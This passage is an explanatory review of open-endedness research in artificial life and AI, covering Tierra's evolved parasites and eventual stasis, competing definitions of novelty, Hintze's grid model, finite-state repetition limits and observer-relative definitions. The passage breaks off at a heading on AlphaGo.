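# Open-endedness in artificial life and AI: what it means, how it is tested, and where current systems fall short

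## Why researchers ask whether a system can keep inventing

A process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and significant things without settling into a final state. The standard example is biological evolution, which began with simple replicating organisms and has produced new forms of life for about four billion years. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbes alone. The field of artificial life studies life-like processes by building them in software, hardware or chemistry. Since the early 1990s, its researchers have tried to build an artificial system that is also open-ended.

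Much of their vocabulary comes from biology. An organism's genotype is its hereditary information, such as its DNA sequence. Its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop from that information. Mutation is a random change in the genotype, often a copying error. Selection occurs when some variants leave more offspring than others, so that their genotypes become more common. An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that applies the same cycle to candidate solutions to a problem. It copies them with random changes, scores the copies and breeds from the best. The fitness function is the rule that assigns the scores. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance it covers before it falls.

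Evolutionary algorithms can solve hard engineering problems, but they do not keep inventing as the biosphere does. Most run for perhaps a couple of days before they converge on a solution or get stuck, according to the O'Reilly essay *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017). Even algorithms that favour variety eventually exhaust their search space, which is everything their encoding allows them to produce. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a robot that walks, but it raises the question of why copying, mutation and selection have not run out of new things to produce in nature.

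Biology's open-endedness is less certain than it looks. Packard and colleagues describe life's continuing creativity as a general assumption, based on the fact that the same physical, chemical and biological mechanisms are still at work. At a 2015 workshop in York, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues described in *Open-Ended Evolution*, Guillaume Beslon of the University of Lyon doubted that biology could keep producing major transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life, in which formerly independent organisms become parts of a larger one. Larger individuals form smaller populations, and in a small population a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread. On this argument, major transitions must eventually stop, even on Earth. Beslon's conjecture concerns only one kind of novelty, however, and the gap between biology's four billion years and artificial systems' couple of days remains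 very large.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray turned this gap into a research problem with Tierra, a system he built at the University of Delaware at the start of the 1990s. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) aimed to recreate something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid diversification of animals roughly half a billion years ago. He complained that most earlier simulations were "dead ended" because the programmer fixed the genes, their possible variants and the fitness function in advance. Tierra has no explicit fitness function. Its organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, and those that copy themselves more often become more common. The genotype is the program's sequence of instructions, and the phenotype is what the program does when it runs.

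The programs live in a block of memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. They compete for memory and processor time. Tierra gives each program a short slice of processor time in turn. When the soup is about 80 percent full, a routine Ray named the reaper starts deleting programs, tending to take the oldest and those that have produced the most errors. Tierra also introduces mutations. It flips bits at random across the soup, and does so more often during copying (about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied). It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly.

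Almost any random change breaks a program written in ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a more tolerant language with only 32 instructions. A jump in this language goes to the nearest stretch of code that matches a short pattern, rather than to an exact address, and that code may lie inside another program. Programs cannot overwrite one another, but they can read and run one another's code, which led to most of what made Tierra famous.

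Each run started from a single hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions. The ancestor locates its own beginning and end, calculates its length, requests a block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy running. After about 400,000 executed instructions, the soup held some 375 such programs and the reaper started killing them. Ray described what happened next in a 1992 working paper.

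Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a single flipped bit changed the pattern marking the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the one marking the end of the program, so the mutant measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring lacks the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls that routine, the search for a matching pattern finds the routine of a nearby host, and the host's code copies the parasite. Under settings that favour small programs, the parasite multiplies faster than its host. Once hosts become scarce, the parasites' calls fail, their errors mount and the reaper removes them. The two populations therefore rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

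Programs of 79 instructions came to dominate some runs, and at least some of them resisted the parasites, though a 51-instruction parasite occasionally got past this immunity. Ray also found hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, control never returns to the parasite, and the code replaces the parasite's stored location and size with the hyper-parasite's own. The parasite's processor time then goes into making hyper-parasites.

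Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour's code to pass execution back to it. Cheaters of 27 instructions eventually invaded these groups, sitting between neighbours and capturing execution as it passed. The sequence took about a billion executed instructions. "Innovation was the surprising thing," Ray told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine.

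These interactions affected how many sizes of organism survived. Ray ran hosts of twenty different sizes together for 30 million instructions with mutation switched off, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he added one parasite at the start, sixteen sizes survived, including the parasite.

Tierra's design pushed evolution in certain directions. *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra* (2015) identifies four sources of bias, but reports that the original innovations still appeared in simulations without three of those biases.

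The programs also became more efficient. The smallest had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor. At the end of a run of fifteen billion instructions, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its loop, while the ancestor copied one. Programmers call this technique loop unrolling.

### Where Tierra stopped

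Ray's early results already showed signs of a limit. In each run that favoured small programs, the programs shrank to a certain size and got no smaller, however long the run continued. That size was 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others, so evolution had evidently become trapped at different local optima, designs that no small change could improve. In runs that favoured neither small nor large programs, sizes stayed near the ancestor's for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped abruptly to about 400 to 800 instructions. The dominant sizes kept changing after that, but they had not moved to a substantially different range by the time Ray wrote.

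One run that favoured large programs produced genomes of more than 23,000 instructions. Length is weak evidence of invention, however, since much of a long program may do nothing. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tried to measure how much of a program's code matters by estimating how much could change without altering its interactions with other programs. In a run of six billion instructions, program length grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity by this measure did not increase. A 397-instruction program that appeared after 3.3 billion instructions had a complexity equivalent to about 34 instructions, compared with about 70 for the 80-instruction ancestor. Standish cautioned that the run was not especially long and that the result depends on what counts as a difference in behaviour.

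Ray similarly concluded in *Evolution of Complexity* (2000) that Tierra goes through a prolonged period of rich adaptation and then "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis".

Tierra's early richness and later stasis gave the field its central problem. Evolution in Tierra stalled even though no goal was prescribed and the programs became part of one another's environment, a main driver of diversity according to evolutionary theory. Before Tierra, it was reasonable to hope that removing the prescribed goal would be enough to keep evolution in a computer going, but the stall meant that something else had to be missing.

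Standish reported a common diagnosis that such systems quickly adapt to a fairly simple environment and use up its possibilities. The physicist Chris Adami and colleagues enriched the environment of Avida, a system modelled on Tierra, by giving programs extra processor time for performing a sequence of arithmetical operations. Complexity then increased, but the experimenters had to supply the operations.

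Ray wanted an environment that was already complex, so he moved Tierra onto a network of real computers, where idle processor time varied from machine to machine and hour to hour. The programs could collect data about other machines and move between them. Ray started this version with organisms that had two cell types, which were groups of parallel processes running different parts of the genome. One type copied the genome and the other gathered data. During evolution, the data-gathering work split into two tasks, bringing the number of cell types to three. Ray took this as a first indication that the network version could generate the growth in complexity that the original had lacked. Standish called the project a mixed success and said it hadn't met its main aim.

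By then the question had spread well beyond Tierra. Participants at the Alife VII conference in 2000 helped draw up fourteen open problems for artificial life. Standish counted about six that directly or indirectly concerned open-ended evolution, and thought the topic was by far the biggest issue at the meeting.

### From open-ended evolution to open-endedness

The word "open-ended" appeared in discussions of machine intelligence as early as 1969. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, found it in a text from that year by Reader, who argued that people can master an unlimited range of tasks because they can learn, and that an intelligent machine would have to learn as well. The artificial life usage has a separate history. Soros, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness*, trace it through Mark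 Bedau's work of 1998 to Kristian Lindgren in 1991 and to Ray. Ray's 1991 paper defined a living system as one that replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. In 2000 Bedau and colleagues included determining what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life in their list of grand challenges for artificial life.

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations or growing complexity without settling into a final state. Researchers soon disagreed about how to define this precisely and how to test for it. Packard and colleagues explain that the field broadened its subject to "open-endedness" because ongoing creative production need not be biological or Darwinian. Researchers studied patents, for example, because each invention opens the way to others.

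Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley connected open-endedness to machine learning. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008), they argued that a fixed objective can prevent a system from reaching it, because the changes that raise the score may lead into a dead end. In a maze built around such dead ends, they found that a search for new behaviour did significantly better than a search for progress towards the exit. Their later paper *Abandoning Objectives* described the method as "decoupling open-ended search from artificial life worlds", meaning that researchers could pursue open-endedness as a feature of an algorithm without simulating an ecosystem.

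The 2017 essay by Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros went further and presented open-endedness as a grand challenge on the scale of AI. They argued that a working open-ended algorithm could invent buildings, music or other algorithms indefinitely, and that it might also be a route to AI, since natural evolution produced human intelligence. Interest among AI researchers grew quickly after that. Sigaud and colleagues counted more than 200 machine learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022, though very few tried to define it.

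Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, treat open-endedness as a requirement for superhuman AI as well as a goal. They argue that human societies accumulate knowledge through open-ended discovery, so a system that outperforms every human across a wide range of tasks must be capable of it too. They add that training on ever larger fixed datasets is unlikely to be enough, since a system eventually has to create and test its own knowledge. The argument depends on including discovery among the tasks, because a machine that surpassed people only at what they already know how to do could be extremely capable without being open-ended.

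### A good result and a continuing supply of results

Tierra's unrolled loop shows why the quality of a system's inventions and its ability to keep inventing need separate evidence. The loop was an ingenious piece of programming that evolved without anyone writing it. Ray learned something from it about the quality of what evolution could produce in Tierra, but nothing about whether anything comparable would follow.

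The sequence from parasites to cheaters is a different kind of evidence. Later forms in this long sequence depended on earlier ones, but the sequence ended. Researchers say a system has reached a plateau when it keeps running but produces no more significant novelty. As far as anyone can tell, the biosphere has not reached one.

Novelty can level off in AI systems, as it did in Tierra. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. According to Hughes and colleagues, it kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before novelty started to level off. They attribute this to limits in the variety of AdA's tasks and the size of its neural network, and they classify it as open-ended only over a finite period.

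Someone who watched only AdA's first three weeks could easily have thought, wrongly, that it would keep inventing indefinitely. An observer could also mistake a long pause for the end of invention, since some Tierra communities barely changed in size for more than a billion instructions and then transformed within one or two million. Researchers who claim sustained invention therefore need to state how long they observed the system and whether significant new results were still appearing when they stopped.

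## How artificial life researchers classify novelty

To know whether a system still produces significant novelty, an observer must first decide what counts as new and which new things are significant. Artificial life researchers used the term "open-ended" for more than twenty years without settling either question. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* and found four kinds of definition. Some authors meant the perpetual production of novelty, others evolution without an upper bound, and others a continual growth in complexity. Many papers also proposed open-ended evolution as a definition of life, but this idea had not been widely accepted.

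Banzhaf and colleagues objected that these definitions depend on terms that are just as hard to define. They thought continual novelty was necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, since a system can keep changing in trivial ways. Growing complexity seemed to them sufficient but not necessary, because bacteria have kept producing novelty throughout their history while remaining fairly simple.

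### Defining open-endedness by what a system does

Participants at the 2015 York workshop separated the visible signs of open-ended evolution, which they called hallmarks, from the mechanisms that might produce them. A steady stream of new adaptations is a hallmark, while a large population, a long running time and a large search space are possible causes.

Tierra shows why it is useful to separate open-ended behaviour from the mechanisms that produce it. If researchers defined open-ended evolution as natural selection without a prescribed goal, Tierra would still qualify after it had stalled for good. A definition based on behaviour excludes the stalled system and lets researchers ask what it lacked. According to Taylor and colleagues, some York participants conjectured that major transitions and certain other kinds of open-ended evolution require a fundamentally new mechanism, while others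 thought researchers might already know enough to explain them.

Alastair Channon of Keele University raised a similar point about complexity. If the definition of open-ended evolution includes growing complexity, researchers can no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow.

Behaviour can also mislead. Channon's example is strings of ones and zeros evolving in an environment that favours longer strings. Each increase in length is a new adaptive trait, so the system never stops producing new adaptations, although nothing interesting happens. He therefore also required accumulated adaptive success to keep rising. He measured this with activity statistics, which track how long evolved components persist.

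### The York and Tokyo categories

The York participants concluded that open-ended evolution comes in several kinds and that one system can show more than one. Taylor and colleagues listed four kinds of ongoing adaptive novelty and two kinds of ongoing growth in complexity.

| York category | Example |
|---|---|
| New adaptations | Programs in Avida evolve complex features that their ancestor lacked |
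| New kinds of entities | Simulated chemical units assemble into larger structures, which then assemble into still larger ones |
| Major transitions | Single cells become parts of a multicellular organism that reproduces as a whole |
| Evolution of evolvability | A change in how organisms copy or repair their genes alters the variants open to their descendants |
| More complex entities | Programs that compete at games evolve more elaborate strategies |
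| More complex interactions | The food web that connects a set of species becomes more intricate |

Each example in the table is a single event or trend, but the York definition requires such events to keep happening. One new adaptation or major transition is therefore not open-ended evolution, although Taylor and colleagues thought that documenting even one major transition could be a significant achievement. The chemical example also fails to qualify because its new entities did not evolve. Steen Rasmussen and colleagues obtained two higher orders of structure in that simulation through self-assembly, without reproduction or selection.

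Most of the systems presented at York produced adaptations that were new only in a quantitative sense, meaning they belonged to a class of possibilities someone had identified beforehand. One example is Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act as molecules. New molecular species keep appearing in it, and they differ in how strongly they bind to one another. Researchers had not established whether any individual species was new in kind. However, Stringmol did sometimes evolve hypercycles, sets of species that sustain one another, and these were a new form of organisation. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed clearer criteria for distinguishing the two sorts of novelty.

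The York categories also overlap. A new kind of entity may exist because it has a new adaptation, and it may be more complex than its ancestors as well, so that a single event falls under three headings. Packard and colleagues replaced the list in 2019 with four "Tokyo categories", after a workshop held in that city the year before. Each consists of the ongoing generation of one of the following:

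- *Interesting new kinds of entities and interactions.* In one simulation of flocking agents, the agents' interactions evolve and so does the large-scale structure of the flock.
- *Evolution of evolvability.* If organisms carry their own copying and mutation procedures in their genomes, evolution can change those procedures.
- *Major transitions.* In DISHTINY, a simulation by Moreno and Ofria, cooperative groups form at several scales, and they might amount to a new level of individual.
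- *Semantic evolution*, or change in what things mean within a system. Users of a photo-sharing website kept combining tags in new ways, which changed the tags' meanings.

Packard and colleagues disagreed about the best way to categorise open-ended evolution, and they expected others to replace their list. They suggested that semantic evolution might only be a special case of new interactions. The place of major transitions in the list is also uncertain. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who introduced the term, regarded past transitions as accidents that might never happen again. On that view, a history with several major transitions need not be open-ended.

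The word "interesting" troubled them most, because it makes the broadest of the four categories vague and subjective. They kept it because a system can produce new entities endlessly without producing anything worth attention. Bedau and colleagues proposed a statistical replacement. They ran a learning algorithm on the stream of US patents and counted a new cluster of technologies as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. This gives a definite number, but it shows only that a cluster exists, and inventors and examiners had already judged the patents. The biologist Michael Hochberg and colleagues instead required an innovation to be a qualitative change in a trait that also benefits its bearer. Their test includes usefulness, but "qualitative" is hardly more precise than "interesting". Other researchers accept the subjectivity and define novelty relative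 to an observer.

Novelty is also hard to count because researchers can collect statistics only on kinds of things they have specified in advance, but they want to detect new kinds. They often define an enormous space of possible entities and start the system in a small part of it. The system then looks open-ended until it reaches the limits of that space.

### Grading novelty by depth

Banzhaf and colleagues based their definition of novelty on this difficulty. They argued that something can be new only in relation to a model, meaning a description of the kinds of things a system contains and how those things can vary. Every model relies on a vocabulary, which they call its meta-model and compare to the key of a map. For example, a diagram of the chemical reactions in a cell is a model, and its meta-model contains concepts such as "reaction" and "enzyme".

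Variation is novelty that the existing model of a system already covers, such as a finch with a slightly larger beak. Innovation requires a change to the model but no new concepts, as when a new species joins an ecosystem. Emergence requires a new concept, as when single cells first formed multicellular organisms. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence, not just variation.

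This standard is demanding because a system must keep enlarging its space of possibilities. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* explains that an innovation enlarges this space, but exploring the enlarged space is only variation.

*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) adopted the three grades and renamed them exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty. Taylor illustrated them with virtual creatures, simulated animals whose bodies and behaviour evolve together. Suppose all the creatures in such a world move like snakes, and the observer's vocabulary includes "moving forward over the ground". The table shows how both schemes would classify a series of later events.

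| Event | Banzhaf and colleagues | Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| Limbs of a new length appear | Variation, which is not open-ended | Exploratory, and open-ended if such novelties keep coming |
| A creature walks on legs | Innovation | Expansive |
| A creature flies | Emergence | Transformational |
| An unrelated creature evolves flight | Innovation at most | Transformational |

Walking is a new way of moving over the ground, so the old vocabulary can describe it, whereas flight needs a new concept. The schemes classify the second origin of flight differently because Banzhaf and colleagues update the vocabulary after each discovery, while Taylor judges every event against the observer's initial vocabulary. Taylor reasons that each such event opens up further possibilities, whether or not something similar has happened before.

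The disagreement over limb length matters more in practice because it determines whether a system that only varies known parts can be open-ended. Taylor counts such exploration as a weak form of open-endedness because a fixed space can be so large that evolution could not visit all its useful points within the lifetime of the universe. Banzhaf and colleagues do not count it as open-endedness.

In both schemes, the classification depends on the observer's choice of model, as Tierra's parasites illustrate. An observer whose model contained only programs that copy themselves would have to add a new type when the first parasite appeared. If the observer's vocabulary had no concept of one program using another's code, the parasite would count as emergence. An observer who had expected parasites would record only variation. Banzhaf and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the observer.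 Their scheme makes researchers state their assumptions, but it cannot settle disputes between researchers whose assumptions differ.

Taylor also used the scheme to ask where the deeper kinds of novelty come from. He divided evolution into three processes: generating a body and behaviour from a genome, evaluating them, and reproducing with variation. If all three stay fixed and individuals do not affect one another, a population climbs to a local optimum and stops. It can keep evolving if organisms alter the processes or the conditions in which those processes operate. For instance, when predators and prey evolve against each other, each keeps changing what counts as a good design for the other.

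Taylor traced thirteen such routes and found that all of them only keep a population moving within its existing space. This could help explain why Tierra stalled even though its programs kept changing one another's circumstances.

A larger space of possibilities has to come from the organisms' building blocks and the laws of their world. Taylor argues that in biology, physics and chemistry always provided these extra possibilities, and evolution reached them through what he calls door-opening states. A structure that evolved for one purpose may also have a useful property of a quite different kind. Combining parts can also create new functions, as when subroutines joined in the right order make a new algorithm, though joining batteries in series only raises the voltage. Most software worlds contain few components with several kinds of properties, so their organisms have few door-opening states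 to find.

### Hintze's model

In 2019 Arend Hintze published a very simple evolving system that appeared to meet the field's requirements for open-ended evolution. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* describes how the system works and criticises the conclusions Hintze drew from it.

Each agent starts at the centre of a two-dimensional grid. Its genome is a sequence of instructions (left, right or forward), which the agent follows. It earns points for each square it crosses, in inverse proportion to the number of other agents that crossed that square. The agents do not affect one another in any other way.

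This scoring rule keeps the population from settling on the same squares. A genome that leads its agent to empty squares scores well and leaves many offspring. The offspring then crowd those squares, so the squares lose their value and selection begins to favour agents that go elsewhere.

Hintze measured a genome's complexity by its size after compression with Zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive sequences more than irregular ones. To measure diversity, he took one random genome from each run of the experiment and averaged, over all pairs, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one genome into the other. Both measures grew exponentially over the generations.

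However, the agents only walked along different paths. Packard and colleagues called the diversity trivial because the entities differ from one another but are statistically very similar. Measuring compressed size doesn't reveal this problem, because a random sequence of turns also compresses poorly and so scores as complex.

Hintze claimed that the model met every requirement for open-ended evolution that several earlier publications had proposed. One of these was a 2015 list by Taylor, which called for:

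- individuals that reproduce robustly
- the ability to produce more complex offspring
- mutations that lead to other viable individuals
- a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions
- a continuing drive to evolve

Taylor replied that Hintze had misinterpreted some of these. Hintze concluded that open-endedness was the wrong target. In his view, the exciting property of an evolving system is the complexity of its solutions. He therefore argued that researchers should give up "the quest for open-endedness for the sake of open-endedness" and define complexity and diversity properly, after which open-endedness might follow naturally.

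Taylor supported the call for better definitions but rejected the rest. He argued that reaching some level of complexity and continuing to innovate are different goals, as had already been clear from Tierra, which was rich at first but later stopped innovating.

Taylor then used his framework to explain why Hintze's agents are dull. Of the three evolutionary processes, only evaluation can change during a run, and it changes only because the other agents move around. The scoring formula, the translation of genomes into movements and the mutation procedure are all fixed. The model can therefore keep exploring, but it has no door-opening states. Each symbol has one meaning, and the world has no physics that could give a sequence of symbols any further meaning. A longer genome produces a longer path but never a new kind of action. Taylor contrasted this with simulated physical worlds, where genes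 specify structures whose interactions with the physics determine what they do.

Hintze's model is good evidence against any test that only checks whether complexity and diversity keep growing. Taylor convincingly explains why the model is dull, but he relied on inspecting its design. The York approach was meant to identify open-endedness from behaviour alone. To do that, researchers would still need a measure that could distinguish the paths in Hintze's model from real invention without knowing how the agents work.

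### Whether a finite computer can be open-ended

One objection is that software can never be open-ended. A computer has finite memory, so a deterministic program with no outside input must eventually repeat itself.

An isolated row of 10 cells, each either on or off, has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible patterns. If a fixed rule calculates each pattern from the one before, the row must return to an earlier pattern within 1,024 steps. The same pattern always has the same successor, so the row then repeats the same loop forever. The same argument applies to a computer with *N* bits of memory, which has 2<sup>*N*</sup> states.

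The limit on the number of possible states is real but usually very remote. Tierra's soup holds about 60,000 instructions of 32 types, which allows 32<sup>60,000</sup> arrangements, a number with more than 90,000 digits. Tierra stopped producing innovations after a tiny fraction of that many steps, so running out of states cannot be the reason it stalled.

Banzhaf and colleagues distinguish theoretical from effective open-endedness. They conjecture that no finite discrete system can be open-ended in theory. A system is effectively open-ended for as long as innovation or emergence remains possible. They believe that life and technology meet this weaker standard for innovation, because these systems could reach only an insignificant share of the interesting states in the age of the universe.

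They are less sure about emergence, because new levels of organisation use up material quickly. If every entity consists of ten entities from the level below, an entity six levels up contains a million basic units. Populations also shrink from level to level, which was the basis of Beslon's doubt about major transitions. A computer's memory is far smaller than the supply of molecules on Earth, so simulations run out of material sooner. Programmers usually save resources by coding some higher-level features directly, such as the boundaries of an individual or the act of reproduction, but those features can then no longer emerge.

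The York participants preferred "ongoing" to "perpetual" novelty for similar reasons. David Ackley of the University of New Mexico proposed judging systems by indefinite scalability, which means that whenever novelty levels off, adding memory, space or individuals raises the limit. No finite series of experiments can prove that this will always work, but researchers can report how far they increased the resources and whether novelty increased with them.

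### Rules that depend on the system's state

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2017) used the repetition limit as a benchmark. They worked with elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells like the one described above. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, possible rules. An isolated row of *w* cells under a fixed rule must repeat a state within 2<sup>*w*</sup> steps.

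They then divided a system into two interacting parts, an "organism" and an "environment", and let the environment influence which rule the organism follows. They defined two properties:

- *Unbounded evolution* occurs if the organism's sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, takes longer to repeat than the limit for an isolated system of the same size.
- *Innovation* occurs if no isolated system of that size could produce the organism's sequence of states under any fixed rule.

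Adams and colleagues call a system open-ended only if it has both properties. The innovation requirement excludes the trivial case of a short strip cut from a much longer row. Such a strip follows one fixed rule, and it can keep changing past its own limit only because complicated patterns keep arriving across its edges.

A changing rule avoids the limit because the same state can lead to a different successor once the rule has changed. Under a fixed rule, returning to an earlier state starts a loop. In a hypothetical example with six states, a system with a fixed rule must repeat within six steps, but one that switches between two rules takes 13.

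Adams and colleagues compared three ways of changing the rule. In the state-dependent version, the organism's next rule depends on its own state, its current rule and the state of the environment. At each step, the program counts how often each three-cell pattern occurs in the organism and in the environment. It then flips the rule's output for each pattern that is present in the organism and at least as frequent there as in the environment. In the second version, the rule depends only on the environment. In the third, each of the rule's eight outputs has a 50 percent chance of flipping at every step.

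With organisms three cells wide, about 42 percent of sampled runs in the environment-driven version were open-ended, compared with 7 percent for random changes and 0.02 percent for state-dependent rules with an environment of equal size. At seven cells, state-dependent rules did best at 1.06 percent, followed by environment-driven rules at 0.7 percent and random changes at less than 0.001 percent. At eight cells and above, Adams and colleagues found no open-ended runs in the environment-driven version.

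They attribute the difference to how each version uses its environment. An organism that copies its rule directly from the environment starts repeating its rules once the environment's states repeat. Under state-dependent rules, the same pattern in the environment can have different effects at different times, because the organism's own state and rule have changed. The method also works unchanged with a larger environment. When the environment was two and a half times as wide as a seven-cell organism, the open-ended share rose to 5.34 percent.

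Adams and colleagues call the state-dependent mechanism scalable, but their evidence is limited. They tested it only on organisms of three to seven cells, and even with the largest environments, the open-ended share fell from 28 percent at three cells to 5 percent at seven. This decline was gentler than in the other versions.

Their definitions don't remove the repetition limit either. A seven-cell organism, its rule and a seven-cell environment have 2<sup>22</sup> joint states, so the whole system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. Only the organism can go longer than its own limit without repeating, which is why Adams and colleagues say that open-endedness can only be a property of part of a system.

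"Innovation" is also a much weaker standard here than in the scheme of Banzhaf and colleagues. More than 99 percent of runs in the environment-driven and random versions were innovative. A seven-cell organism has only 128 patterns, and once it has shown them all, only their order can be new. The closest of Taylor's categories is exploration, but even that doesn't fit, because the cells have no adaptations. The experiment answers the objection that finite systems must repeat within a fixed time, but it doesn't show that a finite system can keep producing anything valuable.

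A separate line of theory, which includes *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), concerns systems with infinitely many possible states. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, cite a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in these systems, provided that they never cycle and each state contains everything needed to calculate the next. Such a system is therefore not open-ended if an algorithm can always predict which adaptations it will produce. The proof does not apply directly to real computers, which have finitely many states.

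López-Díaz and colleagues also tested several rule-changing mechanisms on finite networks of 100 on-off nodes, each running for a million steps. Their score rises when a network keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles. Random changes to the rules scored poorly throughout, as they had in the larger automata of Adams and colleagues. In densely connected networks, rules that allowed or blocked a response depending on the local context scored best. López-Díaz and colleagues present the score as a sign of one aspect of open-ended evolution. Because they fixed the set of nodes in advance, their experiments could not show a new kind of component appearing.

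## Definitions that depend on an observer

Banzhaf and colleagues accepted that their grades of novelty depend on the model an observer starts with. Two definitions from AI research go further by making open-endedness itself relative to a specified observer.

Sigaud and colleagues define a process as anything that generates tokens over time. A token might be an organism's phenotype, a goal, or a policy, which is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. An observer, which can be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty, considers a process open-ended if, no matter how long it has run, it will later generate a token that is new to that observer. An open-ended process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens, so an agent that switches forever among the same few policies is not open-ended.

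The definition is easy to satisfy. Sigaud and colleagues point out that an agent qualifies if its goals are to count to 1, then to 2, and so on. So does a robot that keeps raising its target speed toward its maximum without ever reaching it. They argue that only a naive observer would accept such tokens as new, and that a more demanding one could insist on tokens that are "interestingly new". They also suggest requiring the process to generate new kinds of goals, not just new goals, but concede that the new kinds could also differ only trivially.

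"New" is also ambiguous because an idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history, a distinction that Soros and colleagues cite from the philosopher Margaret Boden. If a student rediscovers a known theorem, it is new only in the first sense, so two observers can disagree about whether it is new without either being wrong.

The infinite horizon makes the definition hard to test. Sigaud and colleagues propose counting the distinct goals an agent has discovered or mastered and extrapolating the curve. They would accept the agent as open-ended if the total keeps growing, even logarithmically, but not if it levels off. The extrapolation can be wrong, as AdA's first few weeks of training illustrate, and someone still has to decide which goals count as new.

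### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues keep the observer but replace the unexplained judgement "this is new" with a failed prediction. Their definition has three ingredients:

- A *system* produces a sequence of artifacts. *X<sub>T</sub>* is the artifact it produces at time *T*.
- An *observer* has a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from those seen up to time *t*.
- A *loss*, written ℓ(*t*, *T*), measures how badly the prediction made at time *t* misses *X<sub>T</sub>*. The expected loss, E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)], is its average over any randomness in the artifacts.

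The system is open-ended for this observer if it is novel and learnable. In the formulas below, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists".

*Novelty:* ∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T*′ > *T*: E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

*Learnability:* ∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t*′ with *t* < *t*′ < *T*: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

A system's artifacts are novel if, with the observer's knowledge fixed at time *t*, for every future artifact there is a later one that is harder to predict. They are learnable if each additional observation lowers the observer's expected loss in predicting any given future artifact. Hughes and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Lisa Soros, who said that an open-ended system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

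In one example, the system is a research lab, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student elsewhere. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, so the sequence is novel. Reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict, so the sequence is also learnable.

Two noisy televisions show what each condition excludes. The first displays uniform random static. An observer can gradually learn the statistics of static, but no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the television is not novel. On the second, someone keeps switching to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution of images. Each switch may surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no information about the next one, so the television is not learnable.

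Hughes and colleagues don't include interestingness as a separate term in their definition. They treat it as part of the loss, because the loss determines which features of an artifact the observer tries to predict. A student reading a paper, for example, attends to its method and ignores its font. The observer must choose the loss before learning anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent a more interesting sequence and credit the system with it.

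Whether a system counts as open-ended can therefore depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, and they might not surprise a superintelligent alien, but an aerospace engineering student could find them both novel and learnable. Specifying the observer makes the claim measurable, for instance by testing how well people predict the system's next artifact. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would eventually agree. Observers would agree if their predictions all came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours simpler ones, though no real observer can carry it out exactly.

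Other researchers have begun to apply the definition to their own systems. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, restates both conditions to present its method as an open-ended system. The method trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

### Time horizons and AlphaGo

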